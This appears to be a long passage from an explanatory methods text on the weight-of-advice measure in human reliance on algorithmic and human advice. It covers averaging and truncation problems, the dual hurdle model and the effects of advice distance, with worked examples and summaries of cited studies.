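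In new sessions in 2025, some students received advice from university linguists instead. They gave this advice a weight of 0.551, slightly but significantly more than the 0.505 that another group gave ChatGPT's advice. Students who saw estimates from earlier participants gave those estimates a weight of only 0.322. Fu and Hanaki also cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which people did not consistently rely more on AI than on their peers for numerical estimates, and a 2022 study by Larkin and colleagues, in which people changed their decisions more for human experts than for AI.

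### Why the studies disagree

The results differ partly because the human adviser varies. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with ordinary participants, and Fu and Hanaki got a similar result when they compared ChatGPT with ordinary participants. The order reversed when Fu and Hanaki compared ChatGPT with linguists. Whether a study finds appreciation or aversion can therefore depend on which people it compares with the machine. This doesn't explain the river forecasts, where the algorithm had a slight lead over an expert.

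Information about accuracy could also matter. People who know only an adviser's label have to guess from it how good the advice is. A stated error rate or feedback after each round gives them better evidence, and since it is the same for both labels, the difference between them should shrink. That fits the null results of Liu and Sinchaisri, who showed participants the outcome after each of these rounds. But Leffrang and colleagues provided both an error rate and feedback, and the difference grew, so feedback is at best part of the explanation. It probably matters whether the feedback shows an adviser who is usually right or one who keeps making mistakes.

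Researchers have also tried to explain the disagreement by the kind of task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, proposes that people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task requires attention to a person's individual circumstances. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people are averse to AI if either condition fails. This explanation fits people's readiness to use AI for stock forecasts. It fits the matchmaking experiment less well. Judging whether two people will like each other seems to depend on individual circumstances, yet participants gave the algorithm more weight. Perhaps they cared less about those circumstances because the date was not for them.

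Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds that consumers have a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It concludes that this aversion often results from how researchers study it. People can dislike AI as consumers and still give its estimates more weight than a stranger's.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that participants in real conversations about a donation found language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But the final donations of people who talked to a language model did not differ significantly from those of people with a human adviser or no adviser. The comparison with human advisers is somewhat less reliable because only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, whereas everyone who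 talked to a language model knew it.

The order of the sources can depend on how researchers summarise the data. When Liu and Sinchaisri fitted one weight to all the answers for each source, the city's AI had the highest weight, at 0.65, against 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. When they averaged individual WOAs, the city's AI had the lowest. The fitted weight depends more on answers where the advice was far from the first estimate. All of these figures were very uncertain, so the data do not support a firm ranking by either method.

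### Low weight and underreliance

A WOA of 0.3 means that a person closed 30% of the gap, not that they should have closed more. For the apartment with a true price of 850, the weight that would have taken each person exactly to the true price is (y − u₁) / (m − u₁), which is 0.875 for Ana, 0.5 for Ben and 0.75 for Dan. For Cleo it is −4, because her first estimate was too high and the prediction was even higher, so she would have had to move away from the prediction. A WOA of 0.3 would therefore have been too low for Ana, Ben and Dan and too high for Cleo. These weights can't serve as the benchmark, because nobody can calculate them until the true price is known.

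Logg and colleagues set a benchmark in advance in a further experiment with 671 people. Some participants received advice from one person chosen at random from a pool of 314, and others from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. The average WOA was 0.24 for the person and 0.34 for the algorithm. Logg and colleagues argue that the right weights were 0.5 for one similar person and 1 for the combined estimate of 314. Participants therefore fell short by 0.26 with the person and by 0.66 with the algorithm. By this standard they underused the algorithm more, even though they gave it more weight. (The paper prints the shortfalls in the same format as the WOAs, so it is easy to mistake 0.66 for the weight that people gave the algorithm.)

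The same WOA could be too high with a different adviser. In Fu and Hanaki's 2025 sessions, students gave the linguists' advice slightly more weight than ChatGPT's, although the linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate. The students could not have known this, and the linguists, unlike the students, had no financial incentive to be accurate. Zhang found that students did not give correct advice significantly more weight than incorrect advice, so one average weight can include both following bad answers and neglecting good ones.

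The national security professionals had a low WOA, and Logg and colleagues also scored their three probability forecasts against what happened. The professionals were less accurate than lay people when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people. This suggests that the professionals would have been more accurate if they had given the algorithm more weight, but the comparison rests on only three events. For one of them, the cyberattack sanctions, the advice put the probability at 12% and the event happened, so a forecaster who ignored the advice may have been more accurate.

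## Small gaps, extreme ratios and the choice of average

WOA is the shift from a person's first estimate to their second, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the model's prediction. When that gap is small, a trivial change of mind can produce a huge ratio, and one such ratio can determine a whole group's average. Researchers therefore remove or alter extreme values before averaging, but they use different rules, and the choice of rule can change the result.

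### When the gap is zero or small

When the gap is zero, WOA is undefined whatever the person does next. Someone who starts at 900, sees a prediction of 900 and then raises their estimate to 950 has no WOA, even though they clearly reacted to something.

When the gap is small, WOA can be calculated but is unstable. If Ana had raised her second estimate by another 10, her WOA would have gone up by 0.025, because her gap is 400. The same change would add 1 to Cleo's WOA, because her gap is 10. Rounding also matters when the gap is this small. If Cleo wanted to move halfway from 890 to 900 but gave all her prices in tens, she would have to answer 890 or 900, so her WOA would be 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

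Small changes in the first estimate can also change the average a lot. Suppose Cleo had started at 899 and still finished at 910. Her shift would be 11, her gap 1 and her WOA 11, and the average for the four people would be 2.81. If she had started at 901, her WOA would be −9 and the average would be −2.19. A difference of 2 in one person's first estimate, on an apartment priced at about 900, would make the group look either extremely overreliant or as if it had moved away from the model's advice.

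*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains why averaging doesn't solve this problem. If the denominator of a ratio is normally distributed, the ratio has no true mean or variance, because values near zero occur often enough to produce enormous results. In the worst case, where the numerator and denominator are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more informative than a single one. Real estimates don't follow these distributions exactly, but the signed distance m − u₁ is often spread around zero, since some people start above the model's estimate and others below it.

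A larger sample may not help either. In Franz's simulations, confidence intervals based on the average of individual ratios were accurate under a smaller range of conditions with 500 pairs of measurements than with 20. The average was biased, and the larger sample only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

### Dropping, truncating and taking the median

The usual fix is truncation, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt truncated values this way in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015), and noted that values outside that range usually make up less than 5% of the data. Truncation keeps everyone in the average but hides what some of them did. Dan, who moved away from the model's prediction, gets the same 0 as Ben, who didn't move, and Cleo, who went past the prediction, gets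 the same 1 as someone who copied it.

Other researchers drop the out-of-range values, which removes Cleo and Dan altogether. Taking absolute values keeps both of them but hides Dan's direction. The results for the four people differ widely:

| Summary | Cleo counts as | Dan counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2 | −0.5 | 0.56 |
| Truncated mean | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Mean after dropping values outside 0 to 1 | left out | left out | 0.38 |
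| Mean of absolute ratios | 2 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Pooled least-squares weight | 2, with almost no influence | −0.5, with about a fifth of the influence | 0.48 |

The largest figure is more than twice the smallest, although all five are calculated from the same twelve numbers. The example exaggerates the problem because it includes only four people, two of whom are out of range.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analysed a more realistic case, five seasons of a Norwegian television game show in which one contestant at a time competed against the viewers' average guess. Contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day, and could win up to about $10,000. Three times per game, they could ask for advice from family or friends, advice from celebrities, or the average guess from their home town before giving a final estimate.

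The 49 contestants took advice 147 times. In three cases the advice matched the first estimate, so Løhre and Halkjelsvik left them out. Of the remaining 144 WOAs, four were below 0 and six were above 1, about 7% in total, and they truncated these. Moving away from the advice or past it didn't seem to help, since the contestants won only two of those ten rounds.

The average WOA was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.64. Dropping the six values truncated to 1 and the four truncated to 0 instead would still give an average of about 0.58. The average is well above the 0.39 in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, but the comparison is loose because the meta-analysis included studies that calculated WOA with either the standard formula or a variant of it.

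The contestants gave the advice a high weight, but their final estimates were off by 22% of the response scale on average, the same as if they had ignored the advice or copied it every time. In 117 of the 147 cases, the contestant and the adviser erred in the same direction, so a compromise between them could not cancel their errors.

Some researchers set wider limits than 0 and 1. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, dropped WOAs below −1.3 or above 1.3, then pulled in any remaining values more than three standard deviations from the mean. The ±1.3 limits are centred on 0, which means ignoring the advice, rather than on 0.5, the middle of the range from 0 to 1. A person can therefore move away from the advice by more than the whole gap and stay in the data, while someone who overshoots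 it by a third of the gap is removed. This lowers the average when both kinds of movement occur. Among the four people, the rule would remove Cleo and keep Dan, and the mean would fall to 0.08.

The median doesn't require a cut-off. It depends on the order of the values, so it is the same whether Cleo's WOA is 2 or 11, and truncation can't change a median that lies between 0 and 1. For the four people, the median is 0.375. But it can jump when many people either ignore the advice or copy it. If 51 of 100 people have a WOA of 0 and the other 49 have a WOA of 1, the median is 0, but it becomes 1 if two people switch from 0 to 1.

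The mean and the median can also rank advisers differently. In the last four seasons of the game show, celebrities' advice had the highest mean WOA (0.63, against 0.61 for the home town), but the home town's advice had the highest median (0.64, against 0.62). Løhre and Halkjelsvik found no significant difference between the sources, so neither ranking is good evidence of a real difference.

### When one group starts closer to the model

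Exclusions do more damage when they affect one group more than another. Phillips and colleagues asked 177 people to judge the age and trustworthiness of 24 faces, with advice each time. First estimates were closer to the advice for age than for trustworthiness, and matched it exactly in 2.6% of age trials and 1.0% of trustworthiness trials. The researchers had to drop these exact matches. Values beyond ±1.3 were more common for trustworthiness (1.4%) than for age (0.6%).

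The average WOA was 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness. Dropping the exact matches can't explain that difference, because the average for age would have fallen only to 0.53 even if every dropped age trial had counted as 0. A study with coarser answers or more accurate participants could lose far more trials.

Suppose two groups of 100 people both have an average weight of advice (WOA) of 0.4. Each group has 50 confident people with a WOA of 0.2 and 50 unsure people with a WOA of 0.6. In one group, which has been trained on the task, 40 of the confident people make first estimates so close to the model's that a researcher excludes them. The same rule excludes only 10 confident people from the untrained group. The averages are now 0.53 for the trained group and 0.42 for the untrained group, so training seems to have increased reliance even though it changed only people's first estimates.

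People may also respond differently to advice that is close to their own answer. In an experiment by Schultze and colleagues, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. They kept their first estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was nearest to it. Dropping the trials with small gaps would therefore remove mostly trials where the advice got zero weight, which would raise the average weight.

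Truncation can bias the comparison even though it removes nobody. Suppose two people ignore the model but can't reproduce their first estimates exactly, so each gives a second estimate that is 20 higher or 20 lower than the first, with equal probability. The one who starts 100 from the prediction has WOAs of 0.2 and −0.2, and the one who starts 10 from it has WOAs of 2 and −2. Both average zero, which is correct. After truncation, the averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so the person who started closer appears to have given the prediction as much weight as their own first estimate. Franz found that trimming, which discards the most extreme values at both ends, made the average ratio much less variable but did not remove its bias.

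Schultze and colleagues avoided most small gaps by having a computer generate the advice from each student's first estimate, adding or subtracting between 5% and 75%. This controls the gap, but it also makes the accuracy of the advice depend on the student's estimate. A researcher who wants to know how people use a particular model has to show them its actual predictions, and some of those will be close to their first estimates.

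### One weight for all the answers

Another approach is to calculate a single weight for the whole group instead of averaging individual ratios. Suppose that everyone closes the same share w of their gap, apart from some error. The predicted shift is then w(m − u₁), and the least-squares weight is the value of w that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual and predicted shifts:

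Σ[(u₂ − u₁) − w(m − u₁)]²

The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2 Σ(m − u₁)[(u₂ − u₁) − w(m − u₁)] = 0

Solving for w gives the pooled weight:

w = Σ(m − u₁)(u₂ − u₁) / Σ(m − u₁)²

The products in the numerator are 120,000 for Ana, 0 for Ben, 200 for Cleo and −20,000 for Dan, which add up to 100,200. The squared gaps in the denominator are 160,000, 10,000, 100 and 40,000, which add up to 210,100. The pooled weight is 100,200 / 210,100, or about 0.48.

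This is still an average of the individual WOAs, but not an equal one. Each person's shift equals their WOA multiplied by m − u₁, so the numerator can be written with WOA in it:

w = Σ(m − u₁)² × WOA / Σ(m − u₁)²

Each person's WOA is therefore weighted by the square of their gap. Ana has 76% of the influence on the result, Dan 19%, Ben 5% and Cleo 0.05%. If Cleo had started at 899 or 901, the pooled weight would still be 0.48. A person whose gap is zero adds nothing to either sum, so the formula needs no special rule for undefined WOAs. However, this also leaves out anyone whose first estimate equals the prediction but whose second does not.

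The pooled weight has the opposite weakness to the plain mean, because large gaps dominate it. Suppose Ben had mistyped his first estimate as 80 instead of 800. His gap would be 820, giving him 77% of the influence on the pooled weight, which would rise to 0.79. Tasks in different units can't be pooled without rescaling, since a gap of $50,000 would far outweigh a gap of 20 percentiles.

A less extreme choice is to divide the total movement toward the model by the total gap, counting movement away as negative. Each person's influence is then proportional to the gap rather than to its square, so Ana has less influence and Ben and Dan have more. For the four people, the result is 220 / 710, or 0.31, which is lower than any of the five figures in the table.

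The best choice of average depends partly on whether people's errors grow with the gap. According to Franz, averaging individual ratios is justified when the denominators stay well away from zero and the errors in the numerator grow in proportion to them. Ordinary least squares suits errors of about the same size throughout. If people's second estimates differ from what their usual weight would predict by about $20,000, whether the gap is large or small, the pooled weight is the better estimate. If they differ by about a tenth of the gap, the average of the ratios is better, provided no gap is close to zero.

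Neither method corrects a careless first estimate. If Ben thinks the apartment is worth 800, types 700 by mistake and then enters 800, he appears to have moved halfway to the model. The slip enlarges both his shift and his gap, because both are calculated from u₁. The formula also assumes that a person with no gap would not move. A regression with free coefficients can test this assumption.

### An experiment in which the order reversed

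In the forecasting game by Liu and Sinchaisri, the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI" in the table below) had the highest pooled weight but the lowest average WOA. The 69 participants played the game as a university course assignment, acting as city managers over 32 main rounds. The first forecast determined a quarter of each round's score and the final forecast determined the rest, so participants had a reason to take both seriously. In six early rounds, they saw advice from one source at a time, two rounds per source.

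| Source | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average WOA | Range of average WOA under eight rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.39 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.45 |

Reporting only the pooled weights could have suggested that people favour their employer's AI, while reporting only the averages could have suggested that they favour human experts.

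The data support neither claim. Liu and Sinchaisri resampled their participants to calculate the intervals for the three pooled weights, and these intervals overlap almost completely. They also compared average WOA between sources for the same people. The average was 0.03 lower for enterprise AI than for personal AI (p = 0.38) and 0.06 lower than for the human expert (p = 0.18), while personal AI and the human expert differed by 0.03 (p = 0.48). These tests don't show that people treat the sources alike, because a sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

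The main averages left out rounds with gaps below five units and truncated the remaining ratios. Liu and Sinchaisri then repeated the calculation with every nonzero gap and with minimum gaps of one, five and ten units, each time with and without truncation. No average changed by more than 0.03, and the order of the sources stayed the same. The minimum gap had little effect because only 3 of the 414 rounds had a gap below five units. The check was worth reporting, but it couldn't have revealed the reversal, because all eight versions average individual ratios.

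With enterprise AI, the pooled weight is 0.27 higher than the average WOA, so participants must have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice on rounds where it was far from their first forecast. For the human expert, the difference is only 0.11. Each source had only two forecasting tasks, so a single task with large gaps and persuasive advice might account for much of this.

Average WOA describes what share of the gap people typically close, counting each round equally. The pooled weight is more useful for predicting final answers because it minimises the squared error of those predictions. It also extends to two advisers at once, unlike a single ratio. When participants saw both AI systems, the fitted weights were 0.37 for enterprise AI, 0.28 for personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast.

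Liu and Sinchaisri tested advice designed around the wrong weights. In some later rounds, they set the enterprise forecast as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's forecast, but on the opposite side. The final error would have been zero if participants had given both sources equal weight and ignored their own first forecasts. The average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 for unadjusted advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusting the forecast this way also required knowing the outcome in advance.

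Other rounds had no WOA for personal AI because participants never saw its advice. To see it, they had to type a code before time ran out. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and ten seconds, but in only 20% with a ten-character code and eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in any of these ten rounds. An average WOA for the rest would describe only people who wanted the advice and typed fast enough. Counting the missing rounds as zeros would also be misleading, because some participants tried to get the advice and failed, as happened in 31 of the 58 attempts in the hardest condition.

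### What a paper should report

A paper should state whether its formula keeps the sign of the movement, and how many answers had a gap of zero, a WOA below 0 or a WOA above 1. It should give these counts for each group, because a total can hide that one group lost many more answers than another. It should also report the typical gap in each group, so that readers can judge whether small gaps could have caused a difference in WOA.

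Researchers should fix the rule for extreme values before they see the results, since the examples above show how much freedom the choice gives them. They should also report the result under at least one alternative that weights the answers differently, such as the pooled weight beside the truncated mean. Changing only the cut-off is a weaker check. If participants have different numbers of usable answers, researchers should state whether they averaged within each person first or counted every answer equally. Confidence intervals should account for several answers coming from the same person.

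It is most useful to publish u₁, m and u₂ for every answer, with a code for each participant, so that anyone can calculate every summary in this section. Løhre and Halkjelsvik could not publish these numbers, because people could have used the broadcasts to identify the contestants. They instead released a file in which they had shuffled each variable separately, which preserves its distribution but breaks the link between a contestant's first estimate, the advice and the final answer. Readers of such a study can't recalculate WOA, so they depend on the counts and averages in the paper.

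## People who ignore, copy or combine

An average WOA of 0.5 can describe two different groups. Suppose a model predicts that an apartment's price is 900, and ten people all first estimate 700. If everyone moves halfway, all ten second estimates are 800. If five people copy the prediction and five ignore it, five second estimates are 900 and five are 700, and nobody has a WOA near 0.5. The mean, the median and the pooled weight are 0.5 for both groups.

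If the true price is 700, the two groups also have the same average error. Everyone in the first group is wrong by 100, while half of the second group is exactly right and the other half is wrong by 200. But only the second group includes people who repeated the model's whole mistake. Which group would do better over many apartments depends on how accurate the people and the model are.

### Three peaks

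Histograms of WOA often have a peak at 0, another at 1 and a third in between. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, credit this observation to Soll and Larrick (2009), who concluded that some people choose between their own estimate and the advice while others average the two. Because the zeros have a large influence on the mean, a mean of 0.3 may look like cautious averaging when it mostly reflects people who kept their first estimate.

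In an early study, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then saw another student's guess for each. The average weight of advice was 0.27. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of the answers, but in 22% it was at least 0.7, meaning the answer ended up much closer to the advice than to the student's own first guess.

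The pattern also occurs with experts and a real algorithm. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British general practitioners (GPs) to judge 20 invented patients each. The GPs estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have bowel cancer, saw the figure from an existing risk calculator, and estimated again. They kept their first estimate in 29.0% of responses and copied the calculator in 27.2%. The average WOA was 0.54, close to equal weight on the calculator and the first estimate, but only 12% of responses had a WOA between 0.4 and 0.6.

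GPs who wanted to keep their first estimate had to type it again, so the zeros don't come from people clicking past the second question. But rounding may have added to the peaks, because GPs answered in whole numbers and the calculated risk was about 4% or less for half of the patients. Rounding probably explains only part of the pattern, since the average gap was 16.5 points.

Truncation can also create peaks. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people judged how much of a display was orange or blue. They answered on a sliding scale, saw a computer's recommendation and answered again, about a hundred times each. The WOAs had peaks at 0 and 1 only after truncation, which had moved the 26% of values below 0 or above 1 to those two points.

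Love and colleagues suspect that most of these values came from imprecise mouse movements when the gap was small. This imprecision could also hide real peaks by scattering the answers of people who meant to copy or ignore the recommendation. Truncation cannot explain the peaks in studies where people type numbers. Soll and Larrick found only 4.6% of values out of range, and Pálfi and colleagues truncated 3%, far fewer than the responses at either of their peaks.

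### The dual hurdle model

Himmelstein's 2022 dual hurdle model treats the second estimate as the result of two stages. In the first, the person declines the advice (WOA = 0), adopts it (WOA = 1) or decides to compromise. Only people who compromise reach the second stage, where they choose a weight between 0 and 1. A standard hurdle model gives one value, usually zero, its own probability and describes the remaining values separately, while this model gives both 0 and 1 their own probabilities.

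The first stage uses multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of several options a person will choose. It calculates two scores, A for declining and B for adopting. Each is a sum of predictors, such as the size of the gap or the label on the advice, multiplied by coefficients that the researcher estimates from the data. The probabilities are then

P(decline) = e^A / (1 + e^A + e^B)

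P(adopt) = e^B / (1 + e^A + e^B)

P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + e^A + e^B)

The exponentials keep all three probabilities positive, and the shared denominator makes them add up to 1. A higher A makes declining more likely relative to compromising, and a higher B does the same for adopting.

The model describes the weights of people who compromise with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values between 0 and 1. It has a mean μ, the average weight among compromisers, and a precision φ, which is high when their weights are close together. The distribution's usual parameters are a = φμ and b = φ(1 − μ). With a mean of 0.4, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.15 when the precision is 10 and about 0.28 when it is 2. Both μ and φ can depend on the same predictors as the first stage, each with its own coefficients.

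Decliners add nothing to the average WOA, adopters add 1 each and compromisers add μ on average, so

average WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

Suppose a company tests two changes to a forecasting tool. One puts a green tick beside each prediction, and the other shows how the model arrived at it.

| Version | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Average weight among compromisers | Average WOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
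| Original tool | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Green tick | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.45 |

For the original tool, e^A is 0.8 and e^B is 0.2, so the denominator is 2 and the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The tick changes both exponentials to 0.5 but doesn't change μ. The explanation raises μ but doesn't change the first stage. Both changes increase the average WOA from 0.30 to 0.45, but the tick makes copying two and a half times as common. If the company is mainly worried that staff will pass on a badly wrong forecast unchanged, the tick is the more dangerous change.

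An unchanged μ doesn't prove that the tick had no effect on people who compromise, because the tick may have changed who compromises. If it turned the most easily persuaded compromisers into copiers, the average weight among the remaining compromisers would fall even if none of them gave the model less weight. If they gave it more weight, the two changes could cancel out and leave μ the same.

The model also cannot represent people who move away from the advice or past it. A researcher has to truncate the data first, which makes Dan a decliner and Cleo an adopter. With slider data like those of Love and colleagues, the model would treat many mouse slips as decisions to copy or ignore. Such data need either a rule for how close to 0 or 1 counts as declining or adopting, or a model that allows for imprecise answers.

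*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* proposed a simpler two-stage model, called "activation-integration", in 2021. People first either respond to the advice or keep their answer, and WOA then describes only those who responded. The model separates people who ignore the advice from everyone else, but it treats a person who copies the advice as a responder with a high WOA. In the study's experiments, participants changed their answers at different rates for AI and human advice. An average WOA would have combined this difference with how far they moved their answers.

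### What the model found in existing data

Himmelstein and Budescu fitted the dual hurdle model to three datasets, all of which had the three peaks. One came from the experiments by Logg and colleagues. In the fitted model, algorithm appreciation comes from the first stage, because people adopted the advice outright more often when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The label does not seem to have driven the weights that compromisers chose.

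This was true of both the lay participants and the national security professionals, although the professionals' low average weights had made them look indifferent to the algorithm.

The second set came from a study of forecasting. In the model's results, people favoured algorithms in the first stage for events far in the future, an effect not detected in earlier analysis. The third came from the experiments by Schultze and colleagues on distances between European capitals. Advice close to a person's own estimate had a low average weight mainly because people declined it. The general tendency to favour one's own estimate came mainly from the weights that compromisers chose.

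Himmelstein and Budescu call the first stage a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort judgement. The estimates alone can't confirm this, because someone may think for a minute before rejecting a prediction, or pick a number near the middle without thinking. Testing the labels would require other evidence, such as response times.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a much larger analysis presented by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues in 2026, applied the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the results varied widely across studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

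The GPs fit this only in part. They declined the calculator's figure less often than they compromised, but they copied it in more than a quarter of responses. Pálfi and colleagues note that people in earlier studies typically copied advice less than 10% of the time, and suggest that the difference may be because the GPs' advice came from an evidence-based algorithm rather than another person's guess. "Compromise" is also a broad category, since it includes every WOA between 0 and 1, even 0.95. About 11% of the GPs' responses were above 0.8 but below 1, nearly as many as were near the middle.

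The type of adviser people say they prefer does not seem to predict whether they will ignore advice, copy it or combine it with their own estimate. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports two studies of geopolitical forecasting in which people said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, people preferred a combination of human and algorithmic sources to either alone, whatever the subject. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. People responded mainly to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

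This finding suggests that researchers who compare sources should first check how far the advice is from people's own estimates. The source may still have some effect, since fitting the dual hurdle model to forecasting data revealed one for distant events.

### Does distant advice get less weight?

Yaniv tested the effect of distance in two further experiments with historical dates. In the first, 48 students answered 24 questions, and for each question a computer then chose advice from 120 earlier answers to the same question. It sorted these by distance from the student's first estimate and picked one that was near, intermediate or far (on average 24, 50 or 94 years away). Yaniv also split the students into a more and a less knowledgeable half by the accuracy of their first estimates.

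In the second experiment, with 76 students, the computer created the advice by adding or subtracting 15 to 20 years for near advice, 40 to 45 for intermediate and 70 to 75 for far.

| Experiment | Students | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers as advice | more knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real answers as advice | less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fixed distances | more knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
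| Fixed distances | less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more knowledgeable students gave distant advice less weight in both experiments. The less knowledgeable students did so only when the distances were fixed. Even then, the pattern was not consistent once Yaniv separated advice pointing towards the truth from advice pointing away from it. People who know little about a subject may have less reason to treat a distant answer as a mistake.

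People can give distant advice less weight and still move further towards it. In the fixed-distance experiment, the more knowledgeable students moved their estimates about 5.5 years towards near advice and about 17 years towards far advice. WOA fell because the gap between the first estimate and the advice grew proportionally more than the shift.

Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, found a stronger version of the effect when students saw two, four or eight answers at once. The students tended to combine the answers close to their own and largely discount those furthest away, so the weight people give one piece of advice can depend on the other advice shown with it.

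Schultze and colleagues argued that three broad categories of distance could not show what happens when advice is very close to the first estimate. They varied the gap in steps of 5% of the person's first estimate and found that the weight on advice rises steeply at first, then declines slowly. Their equation for the experiment on distances between capitals has a coefficient of -0.003 for the gap and 0.153 for its logarithm. The predicted weight rises by about 0.2 as the gap grows from 5% to 50%, then barely changes up to 75%.

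The same shape appeared when 31 students estimated the calories in foods. In a third experiment, 39 students saw advice up to 150% above their first estimate. Some believed their adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier experiment, and others believed their adviser had ranked 78th. The decline in weight at large gaps was more visible than before with the better adviser but hardly noticeable with the worse one, perhaps because students already gave that adviser's estimates little weight.

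The rise at small gaps comes mostly from people who don't change their estimate at all. Once the gap was moderate, people ignored about 20% of the better adviser's advice and nearly 40% of the worse adviser's. They ignored both advisers most often when the advice was close to their own estimate. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people see such advice as practically the same as their own answer.

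The people whose estimates hardly changed had still used the advice. Their confidence rose most when the advice was close to their own estimate. The GPs also gave narrower ranges around their estimates after seeing the calculator's figure, and the ranges narrowed more when that figure was nearer to their own. Advice can therefore influence people even when a WOA of 0 shows that it didn't change their estimate.

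The two sets of results are compatible if Yaniv's "near" advice was already past the steep part of the curve. Using three categories did not in itself cause the difference, since Schultze and colleagues found the same pattern with continuous distances and with four fixed ones in a fourth experiment with 104 students. The two scales are hard to align exactly because a 5% gap makes sense for kilometres or calories but not for calendar years, where the zero point is arbitrary.

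### Evidence from algorithms

Studies with algorithms have found weaker effects of distance. In interviews for an earlier study, experienced GPs had claimed to ignore a cancer algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgement. The GPs in the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues didn't do this. Each extra point of distance added 0.78 points to the predicted shift at very small gaps and about 0.58 at a gap of 50 points. The predicted shift keeps rising with distance across the whole 100-point scale.

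Love and colleagues note that other studies disagree even about whether people give distant advice more or less weight. One found that they give it more, and Logg and colleagues found no effect of distance. In other kinds of task, people sometimes update more when an AI contradicts a belief they were confident about. Love and colleagues suspected that people respond to distance in different ways, which can't be seen in averages. Some might doubt the adviser when its advice is far from their own estimate, others might doubt themselves, and others might always close the same share of the gap.

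Each participant completed about a hundred trials, enough to fit three models to each person separately. In the simplest model, the shift from the first to the second estimate was proportional to the gap between the first estimate and the recommendation. In the second, people gave distant recommendations more weight than close ones, and in the third they gave them less. The simplest model was the best of the three for 63 of the 89 participants in the first part of the experiment and for 50 in the last part. Only four people gave distant recommendations more weight in both parts, and nobody gave them less weight in both.

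This supports a constant weight for that task, but the task was unusually uniform. Participants made the same kind of judgement every time and learned the right answer after each one. The gaps were also small in the parts that produced these results, because the computer was never off by more than 1.5 percentage points and people's first answers were off by about three on average. When the recommendations suddenly became less accurate, average WOA fell from 0.59 on the trial before the change to 0.50 on the first trial after it, though the evidence for that drop was weak. WOA averaged 0.32 over the whole inaccurate phase, when people could see the errors.

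### When only the gap differs

If the weight people give a prediction depends on its distance from their own estimate, two models can have different average WOAs even when people would treat them the same way at any given distance. For example, people might give a weight of 0.1 to predictions close to their own estimate, 0.4 to those at a medium distance and 0.3 to distant ones, whichever model they see.

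| Gap | Weight | Share of answers, model A | Share of answers, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 40% | 60% |
| Large | 0.3 | 10% | 30% |
| **Average WOA** | | **0.24** | **0.34** |

Model B's average WOA is 0.10 higher only because the two models disagree with people at different rates, yet the difference is not much smaller than the label effects that Logg and colleagues found. Model A might even be the better model. If it is accurate and its users are skilled, its estimates and theirs will usually be close to the truth and therefore to each other, so the average WOA will be low.

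The same can happen when two groups of people use one model. Experts may start closer to an accurate model's estimate than novices do, and so have a lower WOA without being more stubborn. Experiments that randomly assign people to see the same number with different labels largely avoid this problem, because the gaps between first estimates and the advice should be similar on average across groups. Researchers should still check this in small studies.

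Researchers who compare different models can design the study so that the gaps between first estimates and advice match. They can set the advice a fixed number of years from each person's first estimate, as in Yaniv's last experiment, or a fixed percentage away, as Schultze and colleagues did. They have to choose, because a gap of 100 is 20% for someone who starts at 500 but only 10% for someone who starts at 1,000.

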